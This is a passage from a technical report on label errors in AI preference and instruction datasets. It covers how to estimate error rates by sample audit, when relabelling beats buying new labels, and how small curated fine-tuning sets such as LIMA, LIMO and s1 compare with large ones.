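| HelpSteer | 3.58% | Cleanlab flags individual answers | Pan and colleagues |
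| HelpSteer2 | 5.7% | LLM judge finds the same flaw in similar answers with opposite ratings | Song and colleagues |

Measured error rates are much harder to find for popular instruction datasets. The best available evidence concerns the chosen answers in preference data, which many teams reuse for SFT. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that three annotators checked 50 examples from HH-RLHF and found more than 40 percent of the chosen answers inaccurate. The researchers drew the sample from a filtered version of the dataset, so the result does not apply to all of HH-RLHF. With only 50 examples, the margin of error is about 14 points.

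Such an answer can still carry a correct preference label if the rejected one is worse, but it is a bad example to imitate. Even some of the perfectly rated HelpSteer2 answers that Song and colleagues examined had invented citations and wrong dates. A team that uses one dataset for both SFT and DPO therefore needs two error rates, one for the answers and one for the comparisons.

### Mistakes, taste and close calls

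A label is a mistake if the annotator would change it after a careful second look, or if it breaks the written standard. When careful people apply the same standard and still disagree, they differ in taste. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of each. In the example of a mistake, a user asks to reschedule something for 10 AM and one answer changes the time to 2 PM. Almost everyone will prefer the answer with the right time, so a label that favours the other is wrong. In the example of taste, one answer offers practical help and the other offers empathy. Both are reasonable, and people will disagree about which is better.

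Asking annotators the same question twice helps to separate labelling errors from differences in taste. If two annotators each repeat their original choice and still disagree, they probably have different tastes. If one of them switches, that person was careless or had no firm preference. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes monitoring annotators by how consistent their own answers are, because checking them against an expert can penalise honest differences.

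Their model of annotation assumes that a person either judges a pair carefully or picks at random. A random pick is right half the time, so someone who guesses on half the pairs gets a quarter of the labels wrong. Two annotators who each guessed on 49 percent of the pairs, and judged the rest correctly, would agree 63 percent of the time. Self-consistency will not settle every case, though, because *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found typical annotators to be inconsistent.

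LLM judges can mark a label as wrong when it reflects an unusual preference. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a preference dataset that records where its annotators come from. In base models, which had only learned to continue text, chosen and rejected answers produced clearly different internal activity. In aligned versions of the models, the difference was much smaller or absent. They concluded that aligned models are unfit to judge preferences that differ from those they learned in training. If a team builds a model for people with such preferences, an audit by LLM judges could replace many correct labels with wrong ones.

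Some pairs have defects that swapping the label would not fix. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge each HH-RLHF pair four times. They filtered out pairs with identical answers, an empty answer or a toxic chosen answer, and pairs on which GPT-4's judgments split two to two. A team that counts all of these as wrong labels will report a higher error rate than one that counts only reversed labels.

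Error rates also vary greatly within a dataset. Wang and colleagues sorted a set of HH-RLHF pairs by how far their ten reward models scored the chosen answer above the rejected one, then had GPT-4 relabel them. GPT-4's labels matched the originals for 95.6 percent of the 500 pairs with the largest margins in favour of the chosen answer. The match rate fell to 54.4 percent, little better than chance, where the two answers scored almost the same, and to 16.4 percent for the 500 pairs with the largest margins in favour of the rejected answer.

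Examples from each part of the range show why. When one user asks for a singer's home address, the chosen answer refuses and the rejected one gives an address. The average score gap between them is 9.16, which under the Bradley-Terry formula means a 99.99 percent chance that a judge prefers the refusal. When another user wants help with a running routine, both answers ask what kind, and the gap of 0.0027 means a judge is about equally likely to prefer either one. A question about how to study for a test has a gap of −5.86, near the bottom of the range, and Wang and colleagues classify its label as incorrect.

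The same average can therefore describe very different datasets. A rate of 25 percent could mean that a quarter of the labels are plainly reversed, or that half the pairs are so close that an auditor's choice matches the original label only half the time. Relabelling would correct the first dataset, but in the second it would mostly replace one arbitrary choice with another.

### Estimating the rate from a sample

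A published rate for one dataset is a poor guide to another, and noisy labels alone are generally not enough to work out how many are wrong. *CleanRM* makes this point to justify collecting a few trustworthy labels, by expert audit or repeated annotation. A sample audit does the same on a small scale. If auditors relabel n random pairs and find that a share p of the original labels is wrong, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is:

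margin = 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

For 400 pairs and a rate of 25 percent, the margin of error is 4.2 percentage points. Rates for parts of the dataset are less precise. If 100 of the 400 pairs come from one source, the margin for that source is 8.5 points at the same rate.

The sample must be random to estimate the error rate of a whole dataset. Song and colleagues found contradictions in 18 of the 70 HelpSteer2 pairs that their method had flagged as suspicious, compared with 4 of 70 in the random sample. Applying the rate from the flagged pairs to the whole dataset would greatly overestimate its errors.

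The auditors should not see the original labels, which could influence them, and they need a way to record that neither answer is clearly better. Suppose they find 60 clear errors and 100 toss-ups among the 400 pairs. The error rate is 15 percent. If they had had to pick a better answer for every pair, about half of the toss-ups would also have counted as errors, raising the rate to 27.5 percent.

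Auditors make mistakes too, and having two of them read every pair shows how many. If they agree on 82 percent of the pairs that have a clear answer, the agreement formula puts each one's error rate at about 10 percent. The team can then correct the result for one auditor, whose error rate is a:

true rate = (observed rate − a) / (1 − 2a)

If that auditor disagrees with 25 percent of the original labels, about 19 percent of the labels are actually wrong. This correction assumes that the auditors' mistakes are independent of each other and of the original annotators'. If the auditors and annotators share a bias, the audit will not detect it.

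One pass over 400 pairs costs $200 at $0.50 a reading, or $4,300 with professionals at $10.75 a reading. If two professionals read every pair and a third settles disagreements on a fifth of them, the audit takes 880 readings, or about 73 hours, and costs $9,460. That is less than 1 percent of the $1.1 million that professionals would charge to read all 100,000 pairs once.

The share of wrong labels can change whether it makes sense to relabel the whole dataset. Relabelling 100,000 pairs at $0.50 each costs $50,000. If 25 percent of the labels are wrong, the team pays $2 for each wrong label it rereads. If only 3 percent are wrong, it pays about $17, and relabelling could make the data worse. If the relabellers err on 10 percent of pairs and their labels replace the originals, the error rate rises from 3 to 10 percent.

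A sample of 400 is usually enough to tell these cases apart, because the margin of error is about two percentage points when the error rate is near 5 percent. But a sample of that size will probably miss a rare fault, such as ten dangerous answers among 100,000 pairs.

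## When is it better to buy cleaner labels than more labels?

A team that knows its dataset's noise rate can spend the rest of its budget on correcting its existing pairs or buying new ones. A convenient unit for comparing the two options is the clean-equivalent label. A noisy dataset is worth 1,000 clean-equivalent labels if a model would learn as much from it as from 1,000 error-free labels.

### What a noisy label is worth

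Suppose one reward model misjudges 10 percent of pairs and another misjudges 20 percent. Against clean labels, they are ten points apart. If a fifth of the labels are wrong at random, the disagreement formula from the discussion of HH-RLHF gives measured error rates of 26 and 32 percent, so the gap shrinks to six points.

Random errors at rate e shrink every such gap by a factor of 1 − 2e and leave the order of the models unchanged. For this reason, as Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains, a learner can still succeed by choosing whichever model disagrees least with the noisy labels. It just needs more labels to see the smaller gap. Sampling error falls with the square root of the number of labels, so a gap 0.6 times the size takes 1/0.36, or about 2.8, times as many. The value of N noisy labels is therefore:

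clean-equivalent labels = N × (1 − 2e)²

At an error rate of 20 percent, 100,000 labels are worth 36,000 clean ones. At 50 percent they are coin flips and worth nothing.

The same factor appears in formal results. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) gives a bound in which the number of labels needed for a given accuracy grows with 1/(1 − 2e)². For preference data, Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, analysed a version of DPO that corrects for random flips. They proved that its error is at most of this order, where d is the number of parameters and n the number of pairs:

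1/(1 − 2e) × √(d/n)

Noise at rate e loosens this bound exactly as much as cutting the dataset from n pairs to n(1 − 2e)² clean pairs would. The proof covers a simplified language model and assumes the team knows the flip rate. It also gives only an upper limit on the damage, so the equivalent number of clean pairs could be different for a real model.

### The break-even price

A perfect audit makes all N labels clean, so it adds N − N(1 − 2e)² clean-equivalent labels, which simplifies to 4e(1 − e)N. If checking a pair costs c, each clean-equivalent label gained costs c / (4e(1 − e)). The audit is a better purchase than new clean pairs at price p when:

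c < 4e(1 − e) × p

Suppose, for illustration, that checking a pair costs $1 and a new expert pair costs $5. A full audit of 100,000 pairs then costs $100,000, which would otherwise buy 20,000 new expert pairs.

| Error rate | Value of the 100,000 pairs now | Added by a perfect audit | Audit cost per clean-equivalent label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 81,000 | 19,000 | $5.26 |
| 10% | 64,000 | 36,000 | $2.78 |
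| 20% | 36,000 | 64,000 | $1.56 |
| 25% | 25,000 | 75,000 | $1.33 |
| 40% | 4,000 | 96,000 | $1.04 |

When 25 percent of the labels are wrong, a full audit adds almost four times as much as buying new pairs would. At 5 percent, the audit is slightly worse. Adding the equivalent of one clean pair costs $5.26 with an audit and $5 with new pairs. The break-even error rate is about 5.3 percent. A team can't distinguish 4 percent from 6 by auditing a sample of 400 pairs, but the choice matters little so close to break-even. At 5 percent, the team would have the equivalent of 100,000 clean pairs after a full audit and 101,000 after buying new ones.

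The result depends heavily on how much a new pair costs relative to a check. The ratio is five in this example because someone has to supply a prompt and two answers as well as a judgement. If the prompts come from users and models write the answers, a new pair may cost little more than the judgement. An audit then cannot beat buying new pairs at any error rate, because 4e(1 − e) is never more than 1. Audits make most sense for pairs that were expensive to create and are easy to check.

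An audit adds less if the auditors delete bad pairs instead of swapping the labels. Deletion adds only e(3 − 4e)N clean-equivalent labels, which comes to 50,000 at $2 each when the error rate is 25 percent and 14,000 at $7.14 each when it is 5 percent. Swapping a reversed label costs nothing extra once someone has read the pair, so deletion is wasteful unless both answers are bad.

A team can also check only part of a dataset. Suppose 25 percent of the labels in a 100,000-pair dataset are wrong. After checking half of it, the team has 50,000 clean pairs and 50,000 noisy ones. If it mixes them, the overall error rate is 12.5 percent and the dataset is worth about 56,000 clean pairs. If it tracks which pairs it has checked and gives them more weight in training, the same data is worth 62,500.

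### When the formula misleads

These calculations apply to a team that wants as many labels as it can afford. If 5,000 clean pairs are enough for the task, buying them new is better than either the full audit or the 20,000 new pairs, because it costs $25,000, a quarter as much.

But if the old pairs suit the task, checking 5,000 of them would cost only $5,000. And by the formula, 100,000 pairs with 25 percent errors are equivalent to 25,000 clean ones, so the team would not need to buy anything. Spending the $25,000 makes sense only if the old data has a problem the formula ignores, such as prompts that don't cover the task or systematic errors.

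The formula also assumes that auditors make no mistakes. If they err on 10 percent of pairs, auditing a dataset with 25 percent errors adds 39,000 clean-equivalent labels instead of 75,000, at $2.56 each. The same audit would reduce a dataset with 5 percent errors from 81,000 clean-equivalent labels to 64,000.

The formula also treats every pair as equally hard. It is accurate when two answers are nearly equal, but it overvalues noisy labels on clear-cut pairs. If judges prefer one answer 88 percent of the time, a label with a 20 percent chance of being reversed carries only about 19 percent as much information as a clean one, rather than the 36 percent the formula gives. This is because random errors obscure the rare votes for the other answer, which show how strong the preference is. Real annotators make fewer mistakes on clear-cut pairs, though, which reduces the overvaluation.

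### Labelling the same pair several times

Instead of hiring better annotators, a team can ask several ordinary ones and take the majority vote. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out when this pays. If each annotator is right with probability p, independently of the others, the majority of three is right with probability:

q = p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If three annotators are each right 80 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 89.6 percent of the time. With five annotators, it is right 94.2 percent of the time. Voting helps much less when each annotator is right 60 percent of the time, since the majority vote of three is then right 64.8 percent of the time.

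One good annotator can be as useful as a group. If three annotators are right 70, 80 and 90 percent of the time, their majority vote is right 90.2 percent of the time. This is barely better than the best annotator alone, and it requires three times as many labels.

A team can also spend its labelling budget on new pairs instead of cleaner labels. Three votes from 80-percent annotators on one pair are worth 0.63 clean pairs, while single votes on three different pairs are worth 1.08. If unlabelled pairs are free, it is therefore better to label each one once. Voting becomes more cost-effective when preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as labelling it. *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* similarly finds that, when items are free, voting on every item takes slightly more labels than labelling each one once.

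Collecting several labels per example and taking a vote is sometimes better than labelling new examples, even when the new examples themselves are free. Sheng and colleagues simulated noisy annotators on 12 ordinary classification datasets and trained decision trees on the labels. On a dataset of mushrooms, with annotators who were right 60 percent of the time and 100 examples to start from, relabelling those examples worked better than labelling new ones. With annotators who were right 80 percent of the time and 50 starting examples, labelling new ones worked better. Relabelling tended to be the better choice once new examples had stopped helping much, because the trees already had enough examples and wrong labels were limiting their accuracy.

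When preparing an item cost three times as much as labelling it, collecting five votes per item beat single labels on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. The annotators in these tests were right 60 percent of the time, which is probably well below the accuracy of the crowdworkers who labelled HH-RLHF.

Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make a case for labelling each item only once. Their method trains a model, estimates each worker's quality from how often the worker disagrees with the model, and then retrains with more trust in the better workers. It needs only one label per item, provided that each worker labels enough items. They proved that labelling many items once is better than labelling fewer items repeatedly when worker quality is above a threshold, and they confirmed the benefit on image datasets, one of them with real crowdsourced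 labels.

Extra votes are more useful if the team chooses which items get them. Sheng and colleagues compared giving every item the same number of votes with giving more to items on which both the existing votes and a trained model were uncertain. With annotators who were right 60 percent of the time, average accuracy across the datasets was 73.7 percent with equal votes and 79.5 percent with targeted ones. Choosing items only by how evenly their votes were split eventually did worse than equal votes, because a few disputed items kept receiving votes while items whose first votes had agreed on the wrong answer received no more.

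Later work supports targeted relabelling. *Clean or Annotate* (2021) proposes relabelling the items whose labels are most likely to be wrong instead of a random selection. *ActiveLab* (2023) tested a method that could either relabel old items or label new ones, starting with 500 labelled items and a pool of 1,500 unlabelled ones. The method's advantage over labelling only new items grew as the annotators made more errors.

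### Mixing cheap labels with expensive ones

Many teams can also choose between a few expert labels and many cheap ones from a model. According to the formula, a label that costs a tenth as much as a clean one is the better buy at any budget if (1 − 2e)² is more than 0.1, which means an error rate below about 34 percent.

In experiments it made a large difference. Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, trained language models to answer two-way questions, mostly about common sense, science and reading comprehension. They set the price of a correct label at $1 and the price of a weak label, produced by a small model with half a billion parameters, at $0.10. A larger model, Llama-3 8B, trained on the weak labels first and then on the correct ones. Mallen and Belrose varied how each budget was split and found three regimes:

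- With $64 or less, it was best to spend everything on weak labels. The team could afford so few correct labels that they taught the model little.
- From $256 to $512, a mixture was best. The weak labels had already taught the model most of what they could, so the next dollar did more good when it bought correct labels.
- From $1,024, it was best to buy only correct labels, because there were enough of them to train the model almost fully.

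The table gives the highest accuracy at each budget, averaged over three of the datasets, and the share of weak labels that achieved it. Guessing would score 50 percent. The third column is for models that were also given two worked examples in each prompt.

| Budget | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt | Weak share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| $17 | 60% | 63% | 100% |
| $65 | 70% | 75% | 100% |
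| $257 | 77% | 77% | 90% |
| $1,025 | 82% | 84% | 30% |
| $4,097 | 87% | 88% | 0% |

At a budget of $1,025, weak labels make up 30 percent of the labels but only about 4 percent of the spending, because they are so cheap. At $257, they make up 90 percent of the labels and a little under half of the spending. The 30 percent share therefore conflicts less than it seems to with the $1,024 threshold, which comes from an average over five datasets.

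Two cheap changes also raised accuracy. At $65, putting examples in the prompt raised accuracy by 5 points, and it hardly mattered whether the examples' labels were correct. At $257, getting correct labels for the items the model was least sure of after the weak stage raised accuracy from 77 to 79 percent. This second change requires pausing training while people label the items, and it brought no gain at larger budgets.

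The formula fails here because it assumes that errors cancel out. A small model tends to get the same kinds of question wrong, and a larger model trained on its labels can learn those mistakes. Correct labels can fix this problem, but more weak labels will not. When Mallen and Belrose used a better weak labeller, with 4 billion parameters, the results from weak labels alone improved and the benefit of mixing weak and correct labels shrank.

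Larger models needed fewer labels. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, 256 or even 1,024 correct examples did not reliably bring out what Llama-3 8B knew, but they brought out most of what the 70-billion-parameter version knew. GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, reached 92 percent with ten examples, the fewest OpenAI's service would accept. OpenAI may have already trained it in ways that make MMLU easy, so Mallen and Belrose treat the trend as weak evidence. If the trend holds, the dollar thresholds will be lower for today's stronger models, and a small set of correct labels will more often be the best choice.

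The dollar thresholds should not guide a real budget. All of the tasks were binary classification with known right answers, and most resembled the models' pretraining data. Mallen and Belrose did not test whether the results hold above 99 percent accuracy, which some safety applications need. The weak labeller had also trained on 8,000 correct labels, which at $1 each would cost almost twice the largest budget in the table. A team that had to buy those labels first would do better to train on them directly.

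### Tests on preference data

Few experiments on alignment data measure how many noisy labels it takes to match one clean label. The most useful one is by Galatolo and Beloucif, who trained a simple classifier called a probe on 500 pairs from HH-RLHF and used it to label up to 50,000 more. The probe's labels matched the original ones on 57 to 62 percent of pairs. By the formula, 50,000 such labels are worth between 980 and 2,880 original labels.

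Galatolo and Beloucif trained five models with DPO on a probe's labels and compared them with the same models trained on smaller numbers of original labels. The probe's labels produced the better model in four of the five cases when compared with 1,000 original labels, but lost in all five when compared with 2,500. For those four models, the crossover therefore fell between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

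The match may be a coincidence, because the calculation treats the original labels as correct. If a fifth of them are wrong at random, the probe must be right more often than it agrees with them, and the formula predicts that 50,000 of its labels should be worth roughly 7,600 to 22,000 original ones. The probe's labels did much worse than that, perhaps because the probe, like a small model, keeps making the same kinds of mistake.

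A result from Liu and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the formula. They added 12 million uncurated preference pairs to their small starting set, and the reward model hardly improved. Even if 40 percent of those labels had been wrong at random, the added pairs would be equivalent to 480,000 clean pairs under the formula. Systematic errors or pairs that taught the model nothing new could explain the result.

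*DenseDPO* (2025) compared the effects of label quantity and label quality on a video generation model. Training on half of the preference labels gave clearly better results than training on all of them with 40 percent flipped. This agrees with the formula but hardly tests it, since flipping 40 percent of the labels should leave only 4 percent of their value.

The noise rate can also affect which kind of reward model a team should train. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) trained reward models on 40,000 preference labels for prompts from HH-RLHF, with error rates from 5 to 38 percent. An existing reward model supplied the labels, with more errors when two answers had similar scores. They tested each new reward model by having it pick the best of 500 answers to a prompt and measuring how much this improved the score from the existing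 model.

Sun and colleagues found that all of their reward models did worse as label errors increased. The usual Bradley-Terry models did best when fewer than 10 percent of the labels were wrong. At higher error rates, performance fell less for simple classifiers trained to tell winning answers from losing ones without using the pairing. When the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed level of annotator skill, the classifiers beat the Bradley-Terry models at every dataset size and improved more consistently as labels were added. For a team with noisy labels, switching to a classifier costs far less than an audit.

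A team can also get cleaner labels from the same annotators by giving them easier comparisons. Sun and colleagues work through an example in which annotators label 67.5 percent of pairs correctly. Doubling how much the answers vary in quality raises that figure to 77.8 percent, as would doubling the annotators' ability to tell answers apart. In their experiments, comparing answers to different prompts also produced better reward models, because those answers differ more in quality. A reward model can easily score answers to unrelated questions on one scale, but people may find it strange to compare them.

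Even when every label is correct, preference pairs can be more useful for training if the two answers differ widely in quality. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) had a model write several answers to each prompt and paired the best one with another chosen at random. With 16 answers per prompt, 2,048 pairs trained a reward model as accurate as one trained on 8,192 pairs with two answers per prompt. The smaller set required generating twice as many answers, 32,768 against 16,384.

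This method saves human effort only if people can pick the best of 16 answers in less time than it takes to judge four pairs. A knockout tournament among 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, so 2,048 tournaments would take 30,720, nearly four times as many as the 8,192 ordinary pairs. Pukdee and colleagues recommend the method when labels are scarce, on the grounds that a tournament among N answers needs at most log₂ N comparisons, but log₂ N is the number of rounds.

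Training methods that tolerate noisy labels can reduce the need to buy either cleaner labels or more of them. Galatolo and Beloucif tried label smoothing, which trains the model as if each label had some chance of being wrong. They applied it to their smallest model, trained on the probe's labels, and compared the result with a model trained on 50,000 original labels. Without smoothing, the probe-trained model lost 63 percent of comparisons. With the strongest smoothing, it lost 33 percent, though most of the improvement came from extra ties.

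Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, went further and corrected labels during training. Their method uses how strongly the model being trained favours one answer to decide whether to keep the label, reverse it or treat the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, it won an average of 60.5 percent of comparisons against ordinary DPO, while the next-best method won 55.5 percent. On one small model, however, it did worse than ordinary DPO, scoring 42.5 percent on a conversation benchmark and 45.8 percent on HH-RLHF prompts.

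Methods that correct labels using the model's own preferences need no new labels, so a small team can test them for the price of a few training runs before paying for an audit. But because the corrections come from the model itself, they are unlikely to fix mistakes the model has already learned.

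## How far can a small set of example answers go?

The clean-equivalent formula assumes that every extra label helps, which is often untrue of instruction data. Several teams have trained capable assistants on about 1,000 example answers, and some found that adding tens of thousands more helped little. How well a small set works depends on what the model could already do and how varied its users' requests will be.

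### LIMA and the style hypothesis

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran SFT on LLaMA 65B, a Meta model that had only learned to continue text, using 1,000 examples and no preference data. They took 400 examples from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and 200 from the how-to site wikiHow. They also picked 150 pieces of creative writing from Reddit by hand, lightly edited 50 tasks from an existing collection, and wrote the other 200 examples themselves, both prompts and answers.

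For its Stack Exchange examples, LIMA took highly rated questions and kept the top answer only if readers' votes gave it a score of at least 10. Simple rules then removed answers that were very short or long, used the first person or referred to other answers. Readers' votes, site moderators and rules did most of the checking for 600 of LIMA's 1,000 examples, so the set is only partly expert-verified.

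Crowd workers compared LIMA's answers with those of other assistants on 300 prompts. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good in 65 percent of comparisons with OpenAI's text-davinci-003, 58 percent with Google's Bard, 46 percent with Anthropic's Claude and 43 percent with GPT-4. These figures include ties, so GPT-4 won outright 57 percent of the time. LIMA also did better than the same base model trained on Alpaca, about 52,000 examples with answers generated by text-davinci-003. The test may have favoured LIMA slightly, because a second group of the paper's authors wrote 230 of the prompts, and Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this group shared some assumptions with the one that wrote the training examples.

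"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" explains its result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns nearly all of its knowledge and abilities before alignment, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it which style and format to use. If so, a small set should be enough if its answers are consistent in style and its prompts are varied. Experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model fit this idea. ChatGPT graded the model's answers from 1 to 6, and filtering the Stack Exchange training examples for quality and style raised the average grade by half a point. Stack Exchange's varied prompts worked better than wikiHow's, which all ask how to do something. Using up to 16 times as many filtered examples brought no improvement.

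LIMA mainly reduced annotation work, since it needed no preference labels and only 200 new answers. Even at $200 an answer, the earlier estimate for contractor tasks that take several hours, those answers would cost $40,000. But Zhou and colleagues warn that writing such examples takes a lot of mental effort and is hard to scale up.

Researchers still disagree about the hypothesis, partly because, as *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out, it does not define "knowledge" or "capabilities". Critics have taken it to predict that performance will level off after very little training, and have shown that this does not happen on many tasks. In support of the hypothesis, *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises evidence that SFT mostly changes how likely a model is to use stylistic words, and that forcing new facts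 into a model during SFT makes it hallucinate more.

One direct test suggests that the subject of the examples matters as well as their style. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) trained Llama-3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 general examples or on 1,000 examples of a single task, either school mathematics or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific examples worked far better on those tasks, even though LIMA's examples are excellent.

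### Letting a machine choose the examples

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpaGasus*, used ChatGPT instead of people to select training examples. They had it score the accuracy of Alpaca's 52,002 answers from 0 to 5 and kept the 9,229 that scored at least 4.5. GPT-4 judged LLaMA models trained on the selected examples to be better than those trained on all of Alpaca. In a human study, three people compared the two kinds of model on 160 prompts. The majority preferred the model trained on the selected examples on 63 prompts and the model trained on all of Alpaca on 33, with 64 ties.

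A random 9,000 examples did worse than the high-scoring ones, so the scores did identify useful examples. Adding more high-scoring examples still helped, because random samples of 3,000 and 6,000 from the selected set did worse than all 9,229. It took about 6,000 to match the full Alpaca set. On MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, the full set led by about two points at both model sizes. The selected set led on three other benchmarks, by less than one point each.

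Chen and colleagues reduced training time from 80 minutes to 14 on four graphics chips. That saves 4.4 chip-hours, or about $13 at $3 an hour. Scoring the 52,002 items would cost $520 at one cent each, the amount Liu and colleagues budget for a bulk machine check. This kind of selection costs more than it saves for a single small model, so it makes sense there only if it produces a better model.

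A much simpler rule worked about as well. In *Long Is More for Alignment*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7B on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest answers, a selection that requires no judge and almost no compute. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained on LIMA's examples in 46.3 percent of comparisons and preferred the LIMA model in 28.3 percent. The model trained on long answers also beat one trained on Alpaca's 1,000 highest-scoring examples, although ChatGPT had given most of the long answers a score of only 3.5, well below the cut-off for AlpaGasus.

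Selecting the longest answers does not always give the best results. AlpacaEval 2.0 is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Llama-2-13B had a win rate of 5.64 percent on it when fine-tuned on LIMA's examples and 4.80 percent when fine-tuned on the longest Alpaca answers. When Zhao and colleagues selected examples from Evol-Instruct, a better dataset, selecting by ChatGPT's scores worked slightly better than selecting by length on the same benchmark.

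Improving the answers helped more than choosing among them. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo criticise and rewrite the 1,000 long answers, which raised Llama-2-7B's win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 3.16 to 6.00 percent. Meta's chat version of that model, trained on 27,000 examples and about 3 million preference pairs, scored 4.96 percent. Rewriting 1,000 answers by machine costs little, so a team with a promising subset should try this before paying for more examples.

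### Does selection beat a random sample?

AlpaGasus and the length rule both started from small pools. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, tested nine automatic ways of choosing examples, including random choice, from pools of up to 5.8 million. The table shows results for Llama-2-7B models trained on 326,000 examples. AlpacaEval uses an LLM judge, TydiQA consists of questions in a range of languages, and the average covers these two and five other tests.

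| How the examples were chosen | AlpacaEval | TydiQA | Average of seven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, balanced across sources | 43.2 | 50.7 | 47.5 |
| Highest perplexity | 5.6 | 49.4 | 36.6 |
| IFD | 57.4 | 39.5 | 35.7 |
| Similarity, small embedding model (GTR) | 35.7 | 54.4 | 48.0 |
| Similarity, model's own representations (RDS+) | 45.6 | 56.3 | 50.9 |
| Mixture designed by people (Tülu 2) | 54.4 | 54.0 | 49.5 |

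IFD compares how hard an answer is to predict with and without its prompt. RDS+ runs every example through the model, averages the model's internal representation of the text, and selects examples that resemble a few dozen to a few hundred samples of the target tasks. Only RDS+ and one other similarity method beat balanced random choice. Training on the examples RDS+ selected came within 0.1 points of training on the whole pool, and did better when it selected more than a million.

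Two 2024 studies had already found that most selection methods do little better than random sampling. *Chasing Random* (Diddee and Ippolito, 2024) compared popular methods across datasets, budgets and benchmarks and found that they often failed to beat random samples consistently. *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale* (2024) tested methods that use no outside model on two pools of about a million examples and reached a similar conclusion. It also found that variety mattered more than quality scores, and that filtering by length reliably improved results.

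Results on smaller pools are still more favourable. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) found that training on 10 percent of a dataset, with several different selection methods, gave better results than training on the full dataset in nearly every test. The dataset may simply have been repetitive and noisy, so a selection method also needs to be compared with a random subset of the same size.

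Selection from a large pool saves compute only when the selected set is also fairly large. Ivison and colleagues found that RDS+ became worth its compute at roughly 326,000 selected examples. In the units used earlier, scoring their pool of 5.8 million examples takes 5.8 million forward passes if the examples are equally long. Their training went through the selected data twice, so training on each example takes the compute of about six forward passes. Training on 10,000 examples takes 60,000 passes, about 1 percent of the number needed to choose them. With 326,000 examples, choosing and training together take about 7.8 million passes, against 35 million for training on the whole pool. Random choice with the same 7.8 million passes would allow training on about 1.3 million examples.

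A team can also spread the compute used to select data over several models. Yin and Rush tested a method that scores examples by their effect on training, and reused part of the work across tasks. The method matched the most efficient alternatives after 10 tasks and beat them after 20. When they counted only training compute, it did better than the other methods they tested. Leaving out the compute used for selection can therefore make a wasteful method look efficient.

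### A thousand worked solutions or a million?

In 2025, the argument moved to reasoning models, which write out long solutions before answering. Their instruction data pairs each problem with a full chain of reasoning, usually written by a stronger model.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 mathematics problems. They started with tens of millions of problems, discarded those that existing models solved too easily, and sampled the rest for variety. They studied candidate solutions together to work out what the good ones had in common, then used rules and a language model to apply that standard and choose one solution for each problem.

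After training on 817 examples, the model's score on AIME 2024, a competition for strong high school students, rose from 16.5 to 57.1 percent. The same base model reached 50.2 percent with OpenThoughts-114k, which has model-written solutions and about 140 times as many examples. With 100,000 examples from another collection, its score fell to 6.5 percent. Training on the 817 examples takes little compute, but screening tens of millions of problems with several models to choose them probably took far more.

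In *LIMO*, Ye and colleagues trained two models of the same size and design on the same 817 examples. The older model, Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, was pretrained on less mathematical data, and of lower quality. It scored 10.0 percent on AIME, while the newer model scored 57.1 percent. This supports the view that a small set draws out an ability the model already has. A team can cheaply test whether its own model has the ability by training it on a few hundred examples before commissioning thousands.

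Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, collected 59,029 questions and had a Google model write the solutions. They then automatically removed badly formatted questions and those that smaller models could solve, and sampled 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring long solutions. The table shows how Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct performed after training on different selections.

| Training set | AIME 2024 | MATH500 | GPQA Diamond (science) |
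|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 at random | 36.7% | 90.6% | 52.0% |
| 1,000 chosen only for variety | 26.7% | 91.2% | 54.6% |
| 1,000 chosen by all the criteria | 50.0% | 93.0% | 57.6% |
| All 59,000 | 53.3% | 92.8% | 58.1% |

The full set's lead on AIME is a single problem out of 30. Muennighoff and colleagues estimated that the true difference could be anywhere from 13 points in favour of the small set to 20 points in favour of the full one. Training on the small set took 7 chip-hours instead of 394, which saves $580 to $1,160 at $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. The team still had to generate all 59,000 solutions before choosing among them.

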